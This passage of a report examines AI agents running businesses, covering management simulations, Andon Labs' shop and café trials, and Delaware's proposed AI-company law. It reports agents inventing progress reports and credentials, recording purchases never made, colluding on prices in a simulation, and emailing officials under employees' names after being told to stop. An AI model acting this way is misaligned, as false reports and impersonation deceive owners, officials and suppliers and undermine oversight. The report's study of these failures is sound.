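of the original error variance. With a correlation of 0.8, a thousand copies remove only about 20% of it, while a thousand independent forecasters would remove 99.9%. A firm could reduce this problem by using several different models, though it would then lose some of the unity that Patel values. Copies do have one advantage here, which is that the firm can correct all of them at once when it finds an error.

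#### Some knowledge does not reach the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners fail because much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and the people who have it can't pass it all on. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words. A machine operator may hear that a motor is about to fail without being able to explain how they know.

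Patel's firm would partly address this problem. If AI copies do all the work, the company can record everything they see, and Ide and Talamàs note that AI can learn tacit skills from examples. But his central system would need ways to merge the experience of millions of copies, and Patel sketches some without showing that they would work. Customers, suppliers and regulators would also be outside the firm, and some of them profit from withholding what they know. In a company with human staff, the central system would lack access to far more of the knowledge.

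Patel also expects the copies to have no interests that conflict with the company's. Today's agents are less dependable. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, helper agents gave inaccurate reports.

#### Rivals can rent the same manager

A brilliant human executive gives a company an advantage because its competitors can't hire the same person, but an AI executive that every company could rent would give none of them an edge over the others. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* notes that many theories of strategy attribute unusually high profits to a superior ability to predict what will be valuable. Firms that all used the same forecasts would tend to enter the same markets and compete away their profits.

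Patel accepts part of this. He expects companies to rely on private data and intellectual property once skilled labour is easy to copy. General Motors could employ the equivalent of Tesla's engineers, for example, but it wouldn't have Tesla's driving data. Firms run by AI could also drive out firms run by people even if no AI-run firm had an edge over another. Customers and the owners of computing power might then receive most of the gains.

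#### People deal with people

Patel's argument is strongest for work inside the firm, where AI copies would replace the employees whom executives now spend much of their time motivating. It is weaker for dealings with people outside the firm, because human customers, investors and officials may want a person to negotiate with and to blame. Patel thinks the relationship between owners and managers would get worse, since the AI managers would know almost everything about the company and the shareholders almost nothing.

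Profits and losses would still provide an outside check, and Patel thinks this is one reason a single giant firm might not take over the economy. A very large company could plan efficiently for years while drifting from what customers want. But this check is slow, so owners who relied only on losses to reveal a bad strategy might find out too late.

### Human and AI managers in simulations

Early tests gave language models self-contained tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which used data from a start-up accelerator and a business competition, found that models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. The models did not have to deal with the consequences of earlier decisions, as they do in simulations.

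In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues had 344 people play a game in which they ran a car company, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. The players, students and managers from a South Asian bank, had to raise the company's market value and avoid dismissal by a simulated board for as long as possible. OpenAI's GPT-4o also played. Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?* quotes the researchers as saying that it beat the best human players on nearly every measure. But TechSpot reported that the board dismissed it sooner, and heise online's *AI as boss* noted that it coped badly with unexpected events. Mudassir's own company designed the game, and GPT-4o is long out of date.

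Two years later, Allen and McDonald (2026) ran a larger comparison. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* compared 34 models with 249 MBA students on Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. Over eight periods, the player divides a research budget between an established battery technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one. Allen and McDonald hid the identifying names so that models couldn't rely on training data about the game, and combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology into one score.

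Models improved steadily until early 2025, when several, led by OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the students' average. Later models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, fell below that average despite being generally more capable. These later models made high profits but invested too little in the new technology.

This ranking depends on how much the score rewards growth, since a score based only on profit would have favoured the later models. Clayton Christensen, who helped design the simulation, is best known for arguing that successful companies fail because they neglect new technologies. The game may therefore penalise caution more than real markets do, where many new technologies fail. Still, models from three companies made the same kind of mistake, which suggests that mixing models from several developers may not remove shared errors. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) also warns of a "conservative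 default" in models reallocating a company's resources, though it has no human results for comparison.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) had players manage a company's finances over a long period of uncertainty, and people did far better than the AI models. Two finance professionals kept the company alive every time and scored $152.2 million. Only 16% of the AI runs survived to the end, and five of the 11 models never did. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, survived 80% of its runs and scored $78.8 million. It is a small model, so here too greater general ability did not guarantee better management. The professionals closed the company's books at a steady pace throughout, while most models followed a very different pattern. The gap is large, but two people are too few to show how well finance managers do in general.

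For now, executives are more likely to use AI as an adviser than to compete with it. Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim studied this use in an experiment where managers evaluated strategic options under time pressure. According to a summary by the Academy of Management's Technology and Innovation Management division, managers with AI considered more factors but felt more overloaded, and their foresight did not improve. They also felt less ownership of their decisions, so real authority could pass more easily to the system while the manager keeps the title.

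## Trials in which AI ran a business

Since 2025 a handful of companies have given AI agents money and let them decide how to spend it, rather than only advise a manager. The agents have run small businesses, such as vending machines, a gift shop and a café. Most of the trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that studies how agents behave when they control real businesses. Much of what outsiders know comes from the company's own posts, and it benefits from the publicity, so journalists' visits are a useful check.

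### The usual set-up

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs organises its businesses. A lead agent acts as chief executive and passes work to sub-agents that handle purchasing, deliveries and messages to customers. The agents' tools include a bank account, a payment card, email and a phone line. People do the physical work and get instructions over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

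Suppose a barista writes that the milk is running out. The lead agent reads the message, checks the bank balance and tells the purchasing agent to order more. It also has to save a note about the order, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a business soon produces more messages than fit. If the lead agent doesn't look up the note a week later, it may order the same milk again.

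### One decision in Amazon's warehouses

The smallest handover gave a different kind of system the right to make one type of decision. According to Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget*, Amazon tested software that moved warehouse workers between tasks every three minutes, and hoped it would save up to 7 million working hours a year. With a new task every three minutes, a worker could receive 160 assignments in an eight-hour shift. No manager could approve them one by one, so the software had real authority over who did what.

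In internal messages, several Amazon warehouse managers asked technicians to switch the system off. One complained that it couldn't distinguish a big, fast worker from an older, smaller colleague when assigning jobs. Hayek thought central planners would lack this kind of local knowledge, although Amazon could presumably record some of it. Amazon replied that the complaints came from a few managers early in the test and don't reflect how the system works today. The messages don't show whether the warehouses ran better or worse with the system.

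### A simulated vending machine

A vending machine is about the simplest business an agent could run. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation, built by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs one for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to exploit it, some deliveries arrive late or not at all, and some customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The test rewards consistency over a long period, because an unnoticed mistake, such as overpaying a supplier, keeps losing money for the rest of the year.

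Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000, based on earning $206 a day for 302 days. According to Epoch AI, even the best models have made only a small fraction of that. But that estimate is a calculation, and people playing the game might also fall for a bad supplier.

In the latest test, three agents ran competing vending machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. That balance can't be compared with the $63,000 estimate, which is for a machine with no rivals.

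The agents soon began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price, then sold below it. If only the final balance counts, an agent has little reason to avoid fixing prices or breaking a deal unless its training or instructions rule these out. A real company could end up in an illegal cartel without anyone there choosing to join one.

### Vending machines with real customers

Around mid-2025, Andon Labs installed a real AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a trial called Project Vend. Lichtenberg describes the premise as an agent running a business with no human input, but Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team". The agents used their tools well and managed small tasks, but they planned badly and often put pleasing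 customers ahead of making money.

One agent decided to sell credit at its happy-hour discount, which amounted to borrowing from customers on very bad terms. If a customer pays $80 for $100 of credit and spends it a week later, the business has borrowed $80 for a week and repaid it with $100 of snacks.

In late 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic put a vending machine run by an AI agent in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. The agent ordered the stock, set the prices and had to make a profit, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the journalists set out to trick the agent and persuaded it to give away everything in the machine, after which the business went bankrupt.

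Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says the Anthropic machine was doing so well after six months that it had become slightly boring. By June 2026 he doubted that people could do much better. His interview with Lichtenberg contains no sales or profit figures to support these claims. The *Journal* staff emptied their machine at roughly the time the Anthropic machine reached six months. Both accounts could be true, since an agent that can serve ordinary customers may still fail when customers try to cheat it.

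A later test suggests that agents have become harder to fool. Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for a *Fortune* conference, and about 25 of the magazine's journalists tried to make it fail. It refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior staff. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived together. It also recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, so a manager relying on its records would have missed the problem. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies only just arrived in time.

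### A start-up staffed by agents

The journalist Evan Ratliff gave AI agents executive jobs at his company, HurumoAI. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) draws on his podcast accounts of the company. Ratliff shared the post of chief executive with an agent called Kyle, and other agents led technology, marketing and human resources. Each agent had a persona, an email address, a phone number and a Slack account. Their main task was to create an app.

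The agents often reported work that nobody had done. The technology chief announced that the app's performance on phones had improved by 40%, although no development had taken place. Kyle claimed to have a Stanford degree and said the company had raised a seven-figure investment. These false claims entered the agents' memory, and the agents later retrieved them as fact.

Ratliff estimates that 10% of what the agents told him was made up. If each report has a 10% chance of being false, a summary based on ten of them has a 65% chance of containing at least one false claim. Ratliff had to check everything, so being the only human executive gave him more work. The agents seldom kept working unless he prompted them, but once started, they could be hard to stop. A joke about a company outing led them to send more than 150 messages about venues and dates, at a cost of $30, before he shut them down.

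He hired a human intern, Julia, to see how a person would respond to being managed by agents. The agents gave her tasks and then lost track of them. One sent her 11 messages in a minute to ask how she was doing. Another fired her by voicemail and then wrote to her as if she still worked there. Even so, Julia said she felt less judged and more comfortable sharing ideas than she would have with human colleagues.

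With a tightly structured process, the agents produced a working prototype within three months. The app browses the internet on behalf of people who want to procrastinate and sends them a summary. It has some users but had earned nothing by May 2026. Many human start-ups have also earned nothing at that age, so the lack of revenue is weaker evidence against the agents than the invented reports are.

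### Andon Market in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a shop in Cow Hollow, a San Francisco neighbourhood. The company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop sells books, candles, prints and games.

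KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported soon after the opening that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After about five months, the shop had taken in around $20,000 and had a little over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), which relays reports from two other German outlets. Running the AI had cost about another $20,000.

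#### What the shop would need to sell

Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays *The New York Times*, gives the rent as $7,500 a month. If the shop keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods (a gross margin of 50%, which is an assumption), the sales it needs are

monthly sales = monthly costs / 0.5

The AI costs about $4,000 a month. The last row of the table is calculated for one person on duty eight hours a day at $20 an hour, or $4,800 a month.

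| Costs to cover | Monthly cost | Monthly sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| Rent and AI | $11,500 | $23,000 |
| Rent, AI and one member of staff | $16,300 | $32,600 |

Actual sales averaged about $4,000 a month, about a quarter of the sales needed to cover rent alone. On these assumptions, the shop loses more than $14,000 a month, and it would still lose money if the AI manager were free.

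The published balance probably makes the shop look healthier than it is. If it started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and has $60,000 left, it has spent $60,000. Five months' rent would account for $37,500 of that and the AI bill for another $20,000. The remaining $2,500 can't be enough to cover all the stock, furnishings and five months' wages. Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs from another account, unless the reported figures are badly wrong.

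Some of the poor sales seem to be Luna's fault. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, though the book usually sells for $25. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found a jumble of goods and no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. He had to buy his drink from Luna by telephone even though a clerk was at the counter, and Luna at first misheard the brand as a lollipop. But a human manager might have failed too, because many shops would struggle with this rent. Andon Labs has no human-run shop to compare it with.

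#### Luna as a manager

Entrepreneur reports that Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. It offered an employee a pay advance through a payment app on which it had no account, and posted someone's salary where other staff could see it. One employee said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the policy had since dropped out of its working memory. Stan reports that Luna made the recommendation after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and then consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

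Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, suspects that the people behind the trial led Luna to fire the worker. This seems fair, since they asked Luna to reread the lateness policy and reconsider a particular employee, which strongly suggests an answer. The worker had also used the company card to buy snacks after Luna withdrew permission. Luna was then too quick to hire, recommending a replacement who had missed the first interview.

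Accounts differ on which model made these decisions. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while an Andon Labs post reproduced in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* (2026) says Luna was running on the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. Without a clear record of when the model changed, it is hard to tell whether a stronger model ran the shop better.

Treating staff well may also reduce profits. According to etailment, Petersson likes the way Luna treats its employees but says more ruthless models have made more profit in other tests. Owners who chose an agent only by its profits could therefore end up with a much harsher manager.

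#### How much Luna decides

Luna's post *On Running a Real Business* says that it approved orders, art deals and staff schedule changes without asking anyone, and that it turned to a human "Board" when a checkout tool broke. A language model's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and the SFGate reporter claims that people have to approve everything Luna decides. The truth is probably in between. Luna seems to handle routine orders alone, but etailment reports that Andon Labs has stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

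The staff also make decisions that Luna appears to make. The clerk Felix Carson told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes stays at the counter because nobody else is watching the shop. Carson still calls Luna a "decent manager", mainly because it is flexible about time off.

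OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists more serious allegations from the shop's first weeks: that Luna made false statements about what it had done, surveilled employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so it is a poor source for the details.

### Andon Café in Stockholm

The café is a harder business to run because food spoils and customers expect it to be available at lunchtime. Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge, initially using Google's Gemini, and the café opened in mid-April 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries and other wholesalers.

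The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona charged one customer $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after itself. If the total includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it. The deals show some commercial skill, but a café can't count on sponsors once the novelty has worn off.

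#### Ordering too much, then too little

Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times, which led to expensive emergency orders, and placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that Mona loses track of orders once they drop out of its context window.

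In May, AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reported that an AI-run café in Stockholm had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left in its budget. By June it had 18,486 of its original 300,000 kronor left, a 94% drop in under three months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Much of the money must have gone on setting up, and new cafés usually lose money at first.

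Andon Labs had by then replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A barista noticed that Mona had begun checking stock down to the last box and asking why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. On the day of the visit, there were no buns to sell because Mona hadn't ordered any. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody was there to unlock the door.

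By November the only food left at the café was a wrapped chocolate ball. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a second-hand account in Vietnamese, reports that Mona stopped ordering fresh food after unsold pastries went to waste in the summer. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left.

A café should accept some waste to avoid losing profitable sales. If it buys 20 buns at 10 kronor each and sells 12 at 35 kronor, it makes 220 kronor even after throwing eight away. If it buys none, it avoids the waste but loses that profit and the sales of coffee that people would have bought with the buns.

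Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days in November. On many days, running the AI cost as much as or more than the café's total sales. The café had little of its budget left in June and sales have been low, so Andon Labs has presumably kept it open by putting in more money.

#### Emails in other people's names

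Mona also deceived officials. It wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. PYMNTS reports that after Andon Labs told it to stop, it did so again under another colleague's name. Bad memory could explain the repetition, but the first email was meant to mislead.

In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) objects that the trial takes up the time of suppliers and officials who never agreed to take part. Mona sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" whenever it needed to undo a mistake. It also sent the police a sketch of the outdoor seating without ever having seen the street, and the police returned it for revision. Willison thinks a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. That would protect them, but it would take away much of the independence that Andon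 Labs wants to study.

### Skyfall AI's claims

The most ambitious plan comes from the start-up Skyfall AI, which announced in July 2026 that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and put its AI in charge of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. Skyfall would try to double the business's revenue within six months. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), citing Forbes, reports that people would keep only legal and regulatory duties such as signing documents and filing taxes.

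In a press release of 9 November, Skyfall AI claimed to be running three businesses with a system called Steve, which it describes as the world's first AI chief executive. It said monthly revenue at one had grown 2.3-fold over the last quarter, and revenue at another had stabilised after falling for five years. The third had joined only a week before.

Outsiders can't confirm these figures from the release, which doesn't name the businesses or give their revenue in dollars. It also leaves out profit. If a business spends an extra $2,000 a month on advertising to raise its monthly revenue from $1,000 to $2,300, its revenue has grown 2.3-fold but it is worse off. Skyfall had been running two of the businesses for "over two months", while the growth covers a full quarter, so some of it may have come before Steve took over. Any new owner who paid attention to a neglected product might have stopped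 its decline.

The release also leaves more to people than the July plan did. A human owner sets the direction and makes the critical decisions. Steve proposes an action, sometimes with a forecast of its effect, and a separate program checks it against the owner's rules. Depending on the rules, the action goes ahead, goes ahead with a notice to the owner, waits for approval or stops. For example, the owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones.

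Such a business could still count as AI-run if most of Steve's decisions, including those on prices and advertising, take effect automatically. If the owner approves every price change, Steve is an adviser, despite the title of chief executive. Skyfall says it will publish a dashboard of decisions for each business, which could help to show whether the business is AI-run if it includes how often the owner steps in.

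### Why good single decisions did not add up

In all of these trials the agents could do most of a manager's individual tasks. They wrote job advertisements, interviewed applicants, found suppliers and answered customers, often at night. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agents are very good with one task at a time but get overwhelmed by a hundred at once. Running a business is more like handling a hundred at once. A manager who makes 50 small decisions a day and gets 98% of them right still averages one mistake a day, so it is important to notice mistakes and not repeat them.

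Poor memory explains the duplicate orders and the lost attendance policy, and engineers may well fix it with longer context windows or better notes. But it doesn't explain why Mona kept the café without food for months while customers walked out. The agent pursued a sensible local goal without connecting it to the purpose of the business. The later models in Allen and McDonald's management game made a related mistake by protecting current profits and neglecting the new technology.

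False reports are a bigger obstacle to handing over authority than bad purchases, because an owner can see 3,000 rubber gloves but can't tell invented progress from real progress without checking. The *Journal* trial points to another risk, that customers will exploit an agent's eagerness to please. Every copy of the agent would share this weakness.

These businesses also relied on people for much of their competence. Staff ignored bad instructions, reminded the agents of things they had lost track of, and went in on their days off to receive deliveries. Andon Labs corrected legal mistakes and employed a woman living near the café who helped with the till and technical problems. This support makes the trials safer for employees, but without it the agents' results so far, already poor, would have been worse.

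### What a convincing test would measure

A better test would compare AI managers with human ones. Researchers could rent 20 similar shops, give each the same budget, and randomly assign agents to run ten of them and people to run the rest. Andon Labs is offering other organisations Pion, its software for running businesses, which could make larger trials practical, although it is only available through a waiting list so far. Customers' curiosity would still be a problem, since an AI-run shop attracts visitors and sponsors that an ordinary one does not. Counting sales to returning customers and running the trial for two or three years would each partly correct for this.

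The main result should be profit after every cost, including the AI bill and the time people spend supervising:

profit = gross margin × sales − rent − wages − AI costs − supervision hours × hourly cost

Suppose a shop appears to make $2,000 a month, but an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends ten hours a week correcting its AI agent. This supervision costs about $4,300 a month, so the shop loses about $2,300.

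Researchers should also log every time a person overrules, prompts or repairs the agent, including when shop staff quietly ignore its instructions. They should compare the agent's reports with bank records and actual stock, and send in customers who try to cheat it. Human managers should face the same checks, because they also make false reports and fall for tricks. The case for AI-run shops would be strong if the agents matched the human managers' profits with an hour of supervision a week. But an agent that needed a full-time engineer would cost the owner more than the shop manager it replaced.

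## Whether the law lets an AI lead a company

An AI agent can run a shop without legally being a director or chief executive, because the company that owns the shop signs the lease, employs the staff and owes the debts. Neither Delaware nor the UK lets an AI be a director, but under the law of either, one could do much of a director's work.

### Who can be a director

More than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*), so the state's rules matter far beyond its borders. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages a corporation or directs the people who do. Every director must be a "natural person", meaning a human being, so neither an AI nor another company can serve.

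The UK is less strict. The *Companies Act 2006* requires every company to have at least one human director, but the others can be any legal person, including a company. An AI is not a legal person, so it can't be a director itself, but it could make the decisions for a company that is one.

Suppose Oak Ltd has two directors, a human and a company called Elm Ltd, and Elm always votes as its software recommends. The software then in effect has one of the two votes on Oak's board. Elm would need a human director of its own, who would have to answer for following the software. Parliament passed a ban on most corporate directors in 2015 that would prevent this arrangement, but the ban has not taken effect, according to the law firm Burness Paull's guide *Appointing and resigning company directors*.

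Some lawyers would like to loosen the American rule. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2017) argues that the rule prevents a useful experiment, in which a company would hire a specialist firm to serve as its whole board. An AI could do much of that firm's work.

### What a board can hand over

The natural-person rule covers only directors. Delaware's statute does not expressly require officers, such as the chief executive, to be human, and it leaves their titles and duties to the company's bylaws or board. But it refers to an officer as a "person" who can resign, and software is not legally a person. If a board named an AI as chief executive, a court would probably treat the AI as a tool and look for the humans in charge of it.

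| Role in a Delaware corporation | Where its authority comes from | Whether an AI could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Usually election by shareholders | No |
| Officer | The bylaws or the board | No express ban, but doubtful |
| Delegate | Instructions from the board or an officer | Yes in practice, as the company's tool |

A board can let a software agent set prices, order stock or approve refunds without giving it a title, because the statute requires only that someone manage the business under the board's direction.

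The board must keep the decisions that the statute requires directors to vote on. It can give a committee most of its powers, but every member of the committee must be a director. Even then, the committee can't change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute requires shareholders to vote on, such as most mergers. Since a committee of human directors can't decide these matters for the board, software can't either.

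Directors can still take an AI's advice. The statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on an outside expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. A director who relies on a finance chief's report is probably protected even if the finance chief used AI to write it. A director who relies directly on a chatbot may not be, because the statute describes the outside expert as a "person".

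### Who pays for a ruinous contract

Suppose a Delaware furniture company lets an AI agent buy its timber and tells it never to commit more than $50,000 at once. The agent misreads an offer and signs a contract to pay $2 million for timber worth $800,000.

If a company's AI agent exceeds a private spending limit when it makes a contract with a supplier, the contract probably still binds the company. American law on electronic transactions allows software to make a contract even if no person reviews it, and the limit usually doesn't help the company unless the supplier knew or should have known about it. The company has a better chance of getting out of the contract if the supplier realised that the agent had made a mistake and took advantage of it.

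Courts have already dealt with similar problems. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that algorithms had made at about 250 times the market price. The losing side argued that the trades were an obvious mistake. Because a program has no knowledge, the court looked at what the programmer had known, and it let the trades stand. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for the false statements it made to a customer.

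It is harder to show that anyone breached a duty. The AI owes no fiduciary duty because it is not a person. The directors do owe fiduciary duties, but Delaware courts don't punish them just because a decision turned out badly. A breach of the duty of care requires gross negligence, and many companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages even for that.

The directors also have a duty to supervise, which Delaware courts developed from the *Caremark* case of 1996. They breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or knowingly ignore its warnings. If the board tested the agent and read monthly reports on its purchases, it has probably met this duty despite the loss. The directors face a greater risk of liability if the reports showed that the agent had already broken its limit five times and the board did nothing. But courts have mostly applied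 this duty to lawbreaking and safety, and are reluctant to extend it to ordinary business losses. A Delaware court ruled in 2023 that officers have a similar duty, so the human head of purchasing could also face a claim.

The company therefore loses $1.2 million, and its shareholders bear the loss. The company might recover some of the money from the firm that supplied the AI, though software contracts usually limit such claims. If the company can't pay, the supplier bears the rest.

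Suing an AI would achieve nothing because it has no money of its own, and punishing it also makes little sense. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fasken, points out that conscience and the fear of prosecution also deter people from wrongdoing, and that an AI has neither. Engineers could train an agent to avoid fines, but it would then be cautious only because people had chosen to make it so.

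### A company with no people in it

In these examples, some human remains responsible. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law might allow a company without any. He used the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form whose owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement. His method has three steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
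2. The operating agreement commits the LLC to act as a particular piece of software directs, and to continue even if it has no members.
3. The person transfers money and the software to the LLC, then resigns.

The LLC could still own property, make contracts and go to court, and the software would control this legal person without being one itself. Under the model statute that Bayern relied on, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without members. He argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, because the statute does not list it among the rules that members can't change.

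Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, took the argument seriously and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he warned that companies under software control would be most successful in crime, where having no human to arrest is a great advantage. A company would also help conceal the software's control, because governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. He doubted that a ban would work, because companies can easily move to another jurisdiction and states compete for registration fees.

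Critics such as Matthew Scherer reply that courts would not read the statutes this way. LLC laws are written for companies with members, and a judge could refuse to keep an agreement in force once everyone who made it is gone. Delaware's LLC law generally dissolves a company with no members unless someone joins within a set time. Banks also usually want to know which humans control an account.

These replies are fairly convincing for an LLC with no members, but weaker for one whose single member never interferes. LoPucki's warning applies to that company too, because its software has the real authority even though a human name appears in the records.

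In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, propose a new legal form for companies that an AI operates with no human in charge. Nay recalls arguing in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI from operating a company this way.

### Delaware's plan for AI companies

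The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company and act on its behalf. Its single owner, called its member, could be a person or a Delaware company. The AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

AICs would exist only within a 30-month trial, and each test could last up to 24 months. A committee of officials, lawyers and technologists would decide who takes part. An AIC's owner would have to be able to shut the agent down, and the AIC would have to tell the businesses it deals with that their claims against the owner are limited.

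The draft rules out Bayern's company with no members, since an AIC that loses its member must dissolve. It also seems to rule out a shop like Andon Market, because an AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty", and the draft's definition of that term excludes individuals. Taken literally, this would let an AIC sell to a furniture company but not to individual shoppers.

#### The timber contract again

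Suppose an AIC with $300,000 in cash and no debts signs the same contract. The contract binds the AIC because the draft makes the AI the AIC's agent. The draft also presumes that the AI intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, and that it knows whatever it can derive from its training. This would help people suing for fraud, who usually have to prove what someone knew or intended. The presumption about knowledge could also be extremely strict, since a language model's training covers a large part of everything people have written.

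The AIC now owes $2 million and has $1.1 million in cash and timber. Who pays the remaining $900,000 depends on which part of the draft a court puts first:

- The member is generally not liable for the AIC's debts, and had provided enough capital when the AI signed. If this settles the matter, the member loses $300,000 and the supplier $900,000.
- The member must also keep adding money so that the AIC's assets exceed its debts plus a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. If that minimum is $100,000, the member has to add about $1 million, and the supplier can enforce this. The member then bears the whole $1.2 million loss.

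The wording gives the supplier a good argument for the second result, but that result would remove much of the protection that the bill's supporters advertise. According to Spotlight Delaware, the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, described this protection as the incentive to take part and compared it to the protection any LLC provides.

The draft imposes a fiduciary duty on the member but not on the AI. Only the member can sue to enforce the AIC's rights under the draft, so a member who breached this duty would ordinarily have to sue itself. A court-appointed receiver might be able to bring the claim while closing the AIC down.

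#### The dispute over the bill

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law allows it. They expect this business to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if the United States provides no legal form for it. An AIC would at least give injured parties an entity to sue and regulators a record to inspect.

Critics answer that a company under human control already provides both. The law professor David Hoffman called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem" and worried that it would let owners outsource liability, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Another law professor, Christopher Bruner, says in the same article that the state has no overall plan for handling the harm that AI-run companies could cause. Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to shield anyone and says the bill defines where liability falls.

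The critics have the better argument on accountability. Owners of an ordinary LLC already have limited liability, so the main changes are that no human manager would answer for decisions and that the bill would restrict some arguments creditors can use against the owner. A supplier can refuse to deal with an AIC, but someone it injures by accident has no such choice and could be left with a claim against a company that has spent its money. Fasken asks whether the state should require insurance or a guarantee from the parent company, and how anyone could trust the AIC's activity logs if the agent can alter them.

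Outsiders would find it hard to judge the trial because, under the draft, the records that companies submit would be exempt from public disclosure. Nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit a company.

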